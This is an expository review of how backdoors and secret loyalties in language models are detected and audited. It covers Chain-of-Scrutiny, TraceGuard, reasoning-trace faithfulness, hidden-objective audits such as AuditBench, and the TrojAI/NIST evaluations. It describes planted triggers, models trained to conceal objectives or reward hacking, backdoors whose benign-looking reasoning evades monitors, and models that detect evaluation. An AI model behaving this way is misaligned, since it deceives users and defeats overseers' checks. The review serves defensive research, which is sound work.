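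Attribution maps have a more basic limitation as a backdoor test. Every image that Lin and colleagues explained already contained the trigger, so the study gives no false positive rate. A map highlights some part of every image, and in a clean image that part may well be a small object in a corner, which could be mistaken for a trigger. Removing the highlighted area to see whether the label changes is not a reliable check, because removing the most important part of a clean image often changes its label too. A buyer who has the model but no triggered image also has no suspicious decision to explain.

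### Asking the model about itself

The simplest approach with a language model is to ask why it gave its answer. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this exposes a hidden rule. In its scenario, a customer uses a commercial model through a third-party service that secretly adds instructions to the customer's prompt. The instructions tell the model to choose option C in any multiple-choice question containing the string "cf", and to conceal the reason.

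This is an easier case than a trained backdoor, because the weights are unaltered and the rule is in the text the model is processing, so the model could repeat it. Even so, asking GPT-4 to explain its decisions exposed only 6% to 15% of the triggered questions, depending on the question set. The figures for GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 were between 20% and 43%. Li and colleagues think the more capable models follow the attacker's rule more strictly.

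On three of the four question sets, the same check flagged a clean GPT-4 on ordinary questions more often than it flagged the compromised GPT-4 on triggered ones, so it was worse than guessing at telling them apart. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it flagged 60% of the ordinary questions and 15% of the triggered ones.

Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer worked somewhat better. With GPT-4o, this caught 43% of triggered questions on one set, with a false positive rate of 28%, and 35% on another, with a false positive rate of 2%.

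Researchers have also questioned models trained to have backdoors. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues found that such models could sometimes report having a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but could not state the trigger by default. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua, Betley and colleagues found that backdoored models that write out their reasoning could often describe their triggers.

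An examiner can test a reported trigger like any other candidate. A "yes" to a question about hidden conditions is much weaker evidence, since a clean model may give the same answer. Suppose a backdoored model answers yes in 60% of trials and a clean model of the same kind does so in 50%. Most of the yes answers then come from how the model handles such questions in general. A "no" is even weaker evidence, because an attacker can train a model to give it.

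### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Chain-of-Scrutiny compares a model's reasoning with its answer. A backdoor links the trigger directly to the planted output, without any reasoning in between. If the model works through the question first, its reasoning may lead to the correct answer and contradict the planted one.

In the first step, the user adds a worked example to the prompt. It shows the model how to restate the question, assess every option, explain why the wrong ones fail, and only then choose. One example is enough, and the user can reuse it for different tasks.

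In the second step, the user compares the result with the answer that the model gave before. Any one of three conditions counts as a sign of manipulation:

- The new answer differs from the original one.
- The reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule.
- The reasoning contradicts the original answer.

The user can check these conditions by hand or give them to a language model. In the experiments, GPT-4 did the checking.

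An invented example shows what the comparison can find. A shop sells pens at £3 each, and a customer pays for four with a £20 note. The correct change is £8, but a backdoor makes the model answer £17.

| Part of the output | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Four pens at £3 each cost £12. | Each pen costs £3. |
| Step 2 | £20 − £12 = £8. | The customer therefore owes £3. |
| Step 3 | The change is £8. | £20 − £3 = £17. |
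| Answer | £17 | £17 |

Trace A does not support its answer, and anyone who compares the two will notice. Trace B does lead to its answer, so the same comparison does not reveal its error, which is that step 2 leaves out three of the pens.

Li and colleagues ran Chain-of-Scrutiny on four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for GPT-4 and Gemini.

| Question set | GPT-4, triggered questions caught | GPT-4, false positives | Gemini, triggered questions caught | Gemini, false positives |
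|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 95% | 3% | 87% | 6% |
| CSQA | 92% | 16% | 71.5% | 24% |
| MMLU | 86% | 19% | 87% | 26% |
| AQuA | 91% | 57% | 81% | 77% |

Across all four models, the method caught between 71.5% and 95% of triggered questions, far more than asking for an explanation did, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 77%. Youden's J, the share caught minus the false positive rate, is 0.92 for GPT-4 on ARC and 0.04 for Gemini on AQuA, where the method flags clean questions almost as often as triggered ones.

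Most of these false alarms come from ordinary behavior in clean models. Writing out the steps often changes a model's answer, and sometimes corrects it, so the first condition flags clean models too. On algebra, models also make mistakes and drift from the format of the worked example, which the checker flags as inconsistency. Li and colleagues suggest dropping the first condition and checking only whether the reasoning matches the final answer. This would catch fewer triggered inputs, but they argue that the missed cases would not harm the user, because the reasoning would already have led the model to the right answer.

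Detection also depended on the trigger. When an inserted sentence or a change of writing style replaced "cf" on CSQA, the share of triggered inputs caught with GPT-4 fell from 92% to 68%, while the share caught with Gemini rose slightly, to 76% or more. Li and colleagues then tested backdoors that give a plausible justification for the planted answer. On school mathematics problems, the method caught 77% of triggered inputs with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini. On a simple letter-manipulation task, it caught 52% with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. The method flagged almost no clean inputs on these two tasks.

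All of these attacks were in the prompt. Li and colleagues expect the method to work on backdoors trained into the weights, because these also act as shortcuts, but they did not test any. They add that small models may not reason well enough for it. The evidence therefore supports Chain-of-Scrutiny as a check on a dishonest intermediary, while its use on a poisoned model file is promising but unproven.

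### Checking every step

Finding a fault like the one in trace B requires checking each step. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a separate model, called a verifier, to do this. It takes the question, the trace and the answer, and labels each step "supported" or "unsupported". A step is supported if it is correct in itself and its premises come from the question or from earlier supported steps. The first unsupported step is the point of fracture.

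In trace B, step 1 is supported, and the first error is the false premise in step 2. The subtraction in step 3 is correct but relies on that premise, so step 3 is also unsupported. A verifier that checked only the arithmetic would accept it.

Guo and colleagues trained four open models, with between three billion and 20 billion parameters, as verifiers. They first trained each one on 4,000 labelled traces, which taught it the format of an audit but left it too reliant on wording. In one case, a trace calculated 813 + 125 where the problem required 813 − 125, and the verifier accepted the step. Token attributions, the text equivalent of an attribution map, showed that the ordinary-looking phrases around the sum influenced its decision more than the wrong sign did.

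Reinforcement learning followed. The verifier earned rewards for keeping to the format, reaching the right verdict, finding the right steps, and giving a verdict that matched its own labels. If K_g is the set of steps that are really unsupported and K_p the set that the verifier flags, the reward for finding the right steps is

r_step = α_tp · |K_p ∩ K_g| − α_fn · |K_g \ K_p| − α_fp · |K_p \ K_g|

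The three terms count the faulty steps found, the faulty steps missed and the sound steps wrongly flagged, and the α values set their weights. Suppose steps 2 and 3 are faulty and the verifier flags steps 3 and 4. It finds one faulty step, misses the other and wrongly flags one sound step, so its reward is −1 if all the weights are 1.

The test set contained 4,100 other traces from arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. It included sound traces and three families of attack. In "latent" attacks, a hidden condition switches the model to a different way of reasoning. In "fallacy" attacks, the trace contains a premise or rule that the task does not support. In "post-hoc" attacks, the model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterwards, or gives a conclusion that does not follow from its steps.

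Guo and colleagues score the verifiers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged cases that are truly faulty) and recall R (the share of faulty cases flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is about 0.85 when precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.8. The headline score averages F1 over the two possible verdicts. It is unusually strict because a verdict counts as correct only if the verifier has also labelled every step correctly. A verifier that labelled each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, would label all seven steps of a seven-step trace correctly only about 70% of the time.

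| Verifier | Latent | Fallacy | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 32.2% | 42.2% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 50.7% | 69.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Chain-of-Scrutiny instructions | 61.6% | 66.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Chain-of-Scrutiny instructions | 76.4% | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, TraceGuard training | 91.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TraceGuard training | 96.2% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
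| GPT-5.6-Terra, instructions only | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Guo and colleagues' training improved the Qwen verifier by 25 to 40 percentage points. This before-and-after comparison is fairer than the one they stress, in which their trained verifier with four billion parameters beats an untrained one with 20 billion, because the untrained Qwen model also beats the 20-billion-parameter model.

GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial model, outperformed all the trained verifiers when given only instructions. It also generated training traces for at least one of the experiments, so the problems may have suited it unusually well. The argument for a small verifier is that it runs on one graphics card, begins its reply in 28 to 43 milliseconds instead of 622, and lets owners keep private traces on their own machines.

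Reinforcement learning also reduced the false positive rate, though not to a level that every user would accept:

| Verifier | After the first stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 22.3% | 14.1% |

The training carried over to new attacks better than to new subjects. When Qwen was trained only on latent attacks and sound traces, its scores on the two unseen attack families were within about two points of its scores after full training. But when it was trained only on commonsense questions, its strict score on symbolic problems fell by 48 points, to 48.5%. The Llama verifier, trained with the same restriction, wrongly flagged 40% of sound symbolic traces. An operator would need labelled traces from the field where the model will be used.

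Guo and colleagues appear to have generated the faulty traces to imitate known attacks, instead of collecting them from models with trained backdoors. The scores therefore show that a verifier can find planted faults in written reasoning, which is a more modest result than detecting a backdoored model in use.

Another difficulty is that TraceGuard treats any unsupported step as evidence of a backdoor, but clean models also skip steps and get sums wrong. By that rule, a clean model that forgot three of the four pens would count as backdoored. An alarm gives the operator good reason to reject the answer, but to suspect the model of having a backdoor, the operator would need to find that the same fault recurs whenever some feature appears in the prompt.

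### Whether the reasoning drives the answer

Both methods depend on the steps the model writes, which may not be the ones that produced the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. This differs from validity, which requires only that the steps be correct. Trace A is valid, but it cannot be a faithful account of how the model arrived at £17. A trace that read "the prompt contains cf, so I choose C" would be faithful even though its reasoning is terrible.

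One way to test faithfulness is to plant a cue. The researcher asks a question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option B, and looks at the cases where the hint changes the answer. In those cases the hint clearly mattered, so a faithful trace should mention it:

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all changed answers)

If the hint changes 80 answers out of 200 and the trace mentions it in 20 of those, the rate is 25%.

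Researchers can also test a reasoning trace by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then letting the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the steps, it probably did not depend on them. An unchanged answer is still ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the inserted mistake, or may be able to answer an easy question without any steps.

*Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (Severi, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models often fail to mention the cues that determine their answers, and that reasoning models rarely acknowledge the hints they act on, even though nobody had trained those models to conceal anything.

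Even a high acknowledgement rate would not show that a model has no backdoor. Researchers can measure the rate only with cues they choose, and only the attacker knows the trigger, so a model might mention every cue they test and still leave out the trigger.

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of backdoors in language models that reason, describes attacks that link the trigger directly to the output and leave the content of the reasoning unchanged. According to the survey, such attacks can get past defences that only inspect traces. In one variety, the trigger makes the model answer without reasoning. An operator could notice the missing trace, though a short answer to an easy question would look the same.

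Severi and colleagues found that backdoored models can show the attacker's behaviour while their visible reasoning looks entirely benign. They concluded that monitors should check whether the reasoning and the final response agree, instead of looking for anomalies in the reasoning alone. Chain-of-Scrutiny's third condition is a check of this kind. TraceGuard's verifier receives both the trace and the answer, and its post-hoc attacks include conclusions that do not follow. But the verifier cannot check computation that the trace leaves out or misrepresents, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

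A consistency check can find more when the reasoning closely determines the answer. In the pen problem, the steps allow only one amount of change, so a wrong answer is easy to spot. But if a manager asks which of two suppliers to use, the trace may fairly describe one as cheaper and the other as more reliable. Either recommendation would be consistent with that reasoning, even if an attacker had planted it.

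## Hidden aims that no fixed trigger switches on

An attacker could train a model to recommend a particular supplier whenever it can do so plausibly. The model can then give fair reasons for its recommendation and still be serving someone other than the user. No single phrase would switch this behaviour on, and the model would word its advice differently each time.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, say a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. They call this actor the principal, which might be a state, a company or an executive at the firm that built the model. A secret loyalty violates a model's integrity just as an ordinary backdoor does, but the attacker may specify only an aim and leave the model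 to judge when and how to pursue it.

### Breadth of activation and breadth of action

Kwon and colleagues' own summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, places these loyalties on two axes. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the model acts for its principal, from a single password to any situation it judges suitable. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself, from producing a fixed output to choosing whatever action would help the principal most.

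Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first two examples below. The third is still hypothetical.

| Example | What activates it | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | One exact sentence about a sunset | Declares its love for a certain politician, always in the same words |
| Narrow secret loyalty | A user whose extreme views, if acted on, would help that politician | Encourages the user to act, in words that suit the conversation |
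| Continuous secret loyalty | The model's own judgement that it has an opportunity | Whatever it thinks will best serve the principal |

A loyalty can also combine a narrow trigger with a broad range of actions, or the reverse. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a password that makes a model pursue a hidden goal by any means it chooses. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, so a class of topics led to one specific action. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty by Kwon and colleagues' definition, but a deliberate one could look much the same.

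Banerjee and Aarne argue that a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in what the model can do. The same kind of data poisoning might produce a simple bias in a weak model and long-term scheming in a stronger one. They think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but could acquire them soon.

### Which measures still apply

Measuring attack success rate (ASR) requires a trigger that the researcher can add to any input and a known output to count. Lamerton and Roger had to replace it with an activation rate, the share of suitable conversations in which a second language model judged that the loyal behaviour had appeared. The activation rate was about 70% for their models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The judge agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms, so the actual rates are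 probably slightly lower.

Most of the scores that measure a backdoor's footprint in input, feature and parameter space also require a trigger that can be added to an input. The five metrics for checking a single image assume that a trigger overrides the content of any image containing it. A hidden aim that responds to the direction of a whole conversation has no separate trigger region that can be cut out and pasted into another input.

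Hashes and signatures work equally well whether or not a hidden aim has a fixed trigger, because they detect any change to a file, whatever its effect. They would reveal the change if an outsider swapped a company's model for a disloyal one. But Banerjee and Aarne count executives and engineers at AI companies among the possible attackers, and an insider could add a hidden loyalty to the model before anyone signs the file.

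Comparing outputs with those of a reference model is less dependable. For semantic backdoors in image classifiers, this worked because the models disagreed sharply on a few of the images. Lamerton and Roger compared each loyal model with the original on ordinary conversations, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives token v a probability P(v) and the altered model gives it Q(v), the divergence is

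KL = average over token positions of Σ_v P(v) · log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

The divergence was below 0.006 for all three models. For comparison, if the original model gave two tokens a 50% chance each and the altered model gave them 55% and 45%, the divergence would be 0.005. An examiner would have to choose conversations close to the activating condition to see a larger difference.

Trigger inversion searches for a fixed trigger or a fixed output. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that sends every image to one label, and BAIT looks for a fixed output sentence. Microsoft's scanner can start from a repeated string, but its final test still depends on recognising what that string makes the model do. A hidden loyalty has no fixed output to find. If a password activates it, there is still a string to search for, but a continuous loyalty has no string either.

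Weight classifiers learn from collections of models with known backdoors, but no comparable collection exists of models with broad loyalties. Khilar's method for recovering a trigger from fine-tuning changes assumes that one token stands out, which is unlikely if the condition can be expressed in thousands of ways.

Activations may be more useful, although Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents relied on a clear internal switch between two kinds of behaviour. A model that looks for opportunities in every request might have no "off" state to compare with. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests checking instead whether a model gives one person or organisation a special role in deciding what to do. But any well-trained model knows a great deal about prominent politicians and companies, so the examiner must distinguish loyalty from ordinary knowledge. Lamerton and Roger expect that white-box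 methods may work where questioning fails, but they did not test any.

A model that weighs opportunities to act on a hidden aim must do that reasoning somewhere, so some of it might appear in the reasoning trace or the activations even when the model decides not to act. This could not happen with a simple link between a trigger and an output.

### Searching by principal

A trigger can be almost any string, but few actors have both the means and the motive to plant a loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training systems would add 500 to 2,000 more. Kwon and colleagues say this focus on particular principals gives defenders a tractable place to start.

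An examiner can give the model the same situation with different names and compare the results. When Lamerton and Roger did this with full knowledge of the loyalty, the loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of responses for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for four other politicians. The comparison is necessary because an unaltered model may also take one politician's side in response to an extreme prompt.

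Besides the names, the examiner must guess the conditions under which the model acts, which are much harder to list. With 25 principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 automated conversations for each combination, an audit would need 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force search impractical for this reason and suggest starting with the most plausible combinations.

A broader loyalty would need less searching, because it would affect more conversations. If a model acts on its loyalty in a share p of realistic tests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

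1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a hidden aim shows up in one test in 1,000, a run of 3,000 tests has a 95% chance of including an example. Behaviour that requires a secret password has practically no chance of appearing in any given test, so running more tests barely helps. Even when an example does appear, the examiner has to recognise it, and one slanted recommendation looks like an ordinary mistake. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, so the behaviour may be rarer in tests than in use.

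*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives further reasons for optimism. One attacker is unlikely to control models from every major company, so models from different companies could check one another's work. This would fail if one company moved far ahead of the others, which is more likely than not according to the essay. Defenders could also plant loyalties themselves and study the traces left behind, which might reveal a usable signature.

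Examiners can also look for hidden aims in the training data. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 to activate 70% of the time. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. If broader aims generally need more data, an examiner with the training set has more examples to find.

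Lamerton and Roger tested this by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. They call the monitoring reliable, which is a strong claim for such small numbers, but even one genuine example would justify an investigation. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which poisoned data got past even a well-informed filter.

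### Auditing a narrow loyalty

In January 2026, Forethought judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results, published four months later, were much less encouraging.

The auditors received increasing amounts of information. At first they knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and then that models can have secret loyalties. At higher levels, they also knew the activating condition, the principal, or both. Their techniques included asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write the user's side of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each level.

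Without the principal's name, no technique exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user activated it. With the name, the best result was 17%, from directly questioning the seven-billion-parameter model. The name helped more than the condition did, which supports searching by principal.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, did no better without the name. When it had both the name and the condition, human reviewers saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models. But the smallest model showed similar behaviour in 70% of conversations before loyalty training and 40% afterwards. An auditor without the original model for comparison could have flagged the wrong model.

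The audits were small, and zero successes in 30 responses is compatible with an actual rate of up to 10%. The models also acted on the loyalty less reliably in Petri's conversations than in those resembling their training data, so auditors missed it partly because it seldom appeared.

### Human investigators and a hidden objective

Skilled people can follow up clues that a fixed list of prompts would miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what it was hiding. They had trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal this objective.

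Four teams with different levels of access looked for the hidden objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Lamerton and Roger report that methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. They also report that direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic access, whereas *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes its success as mixed.

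The experiment shows that investigators can uncover a hidden aim without first having a trigger. But it involved only one model, and researchers cannot repeat it with the same people once they know the answer. In another exercise, investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audit many times. They built 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, covering 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattery, scepticism about AI regulation, and a secret loyalty in the form of a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess.

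The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any matched the planted behaviour. In the table, "assisted" means that another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the technique.

| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
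| Writing the user's turn, assisted | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has started, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools outperformed all the white-box ones. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but reduced it by about 3.5 points on models with the stronger training. Steering towards honesty did particularly badly because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

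A white-box tool could still make a large difference on a particular model. On one that was sceptical about AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in one of 16 audits, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight. But two of the assisted black-box tools succeeded in 15. This model was also one of the 12 that the team had used to develop its tools.

The closest match to a narrow loyalty may be a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. A similar technique never exposed Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty when the auditor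 did not know the principal, and exposed it in at most 10% of responses when the auditor knew only the principal's name. But they used only ten prompts and counted only an admission or the loyal behaviour itself, so an investigator who could ask further questions might have found clues in some of the responses they counted as failures.

The investigator sometimes failed to follow up on clues from its tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder highlighted features related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better investigator might therefore find more with the same white-box tools.

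A buyer could conclude less from one audit than the success rates suggest. A successful audit gives the buyer ten guesses, of which only one may be right. The published rates also cover only models with planted behaviours, so they do not measure how often the investigator would make an equally convincing false claim about a clean model.

### When questioning works

Black-box tools may do well in these tests because the tested models reveal more than a carefully prepared model would. *Pando* (2026) compared models that explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. For false or missing explanations, the paper singles out gradient-based attribution.

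*How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often models with planted biases mentioned the bias in their reasoning traces. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of black-box audits. Severi and colleagues have shown that a backdoored model's visible reasoning can look entirely benign, so an examiner cannot count on finding such mentions in a model that an attacker prepared.

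The choice of test models also affects the comparison. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although all the groups had the same 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours would help with naturally occurring ones.

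No audit has yet tested the broadest kind of loyalty, in which a model decides for itself when and how to act for a principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce such a model.

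## How well detectors hold up in independent tests

Most published detection rates come from the people who built the detector. They usually also chose the attacks, trained the test models and set the threshold, and those choices may partly explain a good result. In an independent test, somebody else makes those choices and keeps the test models hidden. TrojAI ran such tests for several years.

### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

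IARPA paid research teams to build detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them in a series of rounds, each devoted to one kind of task. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models for each round, about half of them with backdoors. The teams received some of these models, labeled to show which had backdoors, to develop their detectors. NIST tested the detectors on a hidden set of models and published the scores on a leaderboard. It also held back a second set, because a team that submits every 12 hours can gradually tune its detector to the hidden test set.

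The teams sent in programs, which NIST ran on the hidden models using a machine with no network connection. If NIST had sent the models out instead, researchers could have studied each one by hand, and the results would partly have measured the researchers' skill.

| Kind of task | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
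| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Only 1% of TrojAI's 19,264 models are large language models, so TrojAI provides the least evidence about the systems that now matter most to many buyers.

NIST varied the backdoors to find out what made them hard to detect. Some triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. Others recoloured the whole picture like a photo filter. Later rounds also gave the teams fewer example models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer may have no more than that.

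Some rounds were easier than NIST intended. In the first round on large language models, each trigger was a fixed phrase with a fixed response. A model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words when given the first. Several teams got perfect scores on that round, which had only 12 test models. For a later round, NIST trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product, in words that varied with the question.

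### What the scores reward

NIST first ranked the teams by cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability p of being backdoored, and pays a cost that depends on the truth:

cost for a clean model = −ln(1 − p)

cost for a backdoored model = −ln p

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Suppose a detector wrongly suspects a clean model. If it gives p = 0.9, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If it gives p = 0.999, the penalty is −ln 0.001, or 6.9, which is three times as large. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models, so it stays the same unless a backdoored model has a p between 0.9 and 0.999.

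Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities. In one round, a team's AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966 over its last 14 or so submissions, while its cross-entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26. The team had mostly adjusted the confidence of its detector's predictions, without getting much better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

The detector with the best cross-entropy may not have the best AUC. In round 12, one team's detector gave every model a score of either 0 or 0.92. It had the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. A detector would get those figures if it caught all 60 backdoored models and wrongly flagged five of the 60 clean ones. Another of the team's detectors, which used a full range of scores, had the round's best AUC, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy, 0.244.

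The programme eventually made AUC its main measure, which was reasonable for comparing methods but removed the incentive to produce meaningful probabilities. A high AUC does not show that a detector's probabilities are accurate, and a buyer who reads "90% likely to be backdoored" needs an accurate figure.

For attempts to remove a backdoor, NIST used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

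If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. This makes fidelity too high for destructive repairs, because a model that only guesses is still expected to score 25%. A repair that eliminates the backdoor but reduces a model's score from 59% to 25% has a fidelity of 0.42. Two entries on the language-model leaderboard reduced models to about 25%.

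### From one round to the next

A detector can do well on hidden models because it has learned general signs of a backdoor or just the characteristics of that round's models. The evaluation team tried to distinguish these explanations by taking detectors from three early image rounds and running each on the other rounds' models. This was a mild test of transfer because all the models were image classifiers.

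Many detectors failed this test. One team's detector did well on its own round, the middle of the three, but poorly on the other two. The most successful group, which included researchers from Purdue and Rutgers, improved over the rounds. Its detectors from the first of these rounds did poorly on the last, but some of its detectors from the last round did well on the first and passably on the middle one. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, and it suggests that exposure to more varied models helps.

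Detectors also overfitted to the example models. Three of that group's submissions to the last of these rounds scored very well on the examples and poorly on the hidden models. The group's next submission did worse on the examples but improved enough on the hidden models to meet the round's target. The evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set, because test-set scores were not much better than scores on the held-back models.

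Most detectors handled familiar network designs and datasets, but their accuracy also varied with training settings that a buyer would seldom know, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the number of examples processed at a time. They also tended to do worse on models with few classes and on newer designs.

A detector's own settings can matter as much. The evaluators took an International Computer Science Institute detector that had an AUC of 0.987 on an object-detection round and retrained it 128 times for each of six settings, changing one setting at a time. They ran every version on 119 models and counted wrong verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. Verdicts were wrong 1% of the time when they varied the minimum size of a group in the detector's decision trees, but 21% of the time, and 27% on clean models, when they varied the number of features each tree could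 consider. An examiner who retrains a published detector for a new kind of model would have to choose these settings again, without hidden models to check the choice.

The general idea behind a detection method often carried over from one kind of task to another, such as from images to text, but the teams had to do substantial work beyond retraining to adapt it. The programme produced no detector that a buyer could apply to every model.

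### Combining detectors

Combining detectors that make different mistakes can improve predictions. The evaluators tested this by feeding several detectors' scores into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In one image round, a forest that used 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on models outside its training data, and one that used only five of those detectors, with all three teams represented, had 0.149. Forests limited to a single team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23 on average.

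The benefit therefore came mainly from variety. Adding detectors could make results worse when data was scarce. In a language round with seven detectors from two teams, the evaluators built 1,000 forests on random subsets of the data. About 1% of the forests using all seven detectors had a cross-entropy above 0.4, while no forest using a selected four exceeded 0.33.

Reese and colleagues add that combined detectors sometimes did worse on the held-out models than on the test set. A forest must also be trained on models labelled as clean or backdoored, so a buyer without such models could not build one this way.

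### Unreliable backdoors and large language models

The backdoors in TrojAI's official models nearly always worked, because NIST rejected models in which the planted behaviour was weak. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor, because one that works a third of the time can still do damage if many people use the model.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether detectors would catch the rejected models. In a question-answering round, the official backdoors had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of success, and most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detection was hardly worse, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05 across all submissions.

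The result was very different for large language models. The four best detectors from the first such round had separated the official models perfectly. On 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, their results varied widely, and the worst did no better than chance. Twelve models are too few to estimate the typical drop, but they show that a perfect score on reliable backdoors may not extend to unreliable ones.

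The final report calls large language models a security crisis. The difficulties of searching text for a trigger remain unsolved, and models have grown faster than the defences. The largest model in TrojAI had nine billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues leave larger models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents to future research.

### Natural trojans

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts. For example, if a network learns to identify buildings from satellite photographs in which most schools have a football pitch nearby, it may treat a pitch as strong evidence of a school and misread a military base that has one. An army that discovered this shortcut could build a pitch on its base, and the pitch would work much like a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the network.

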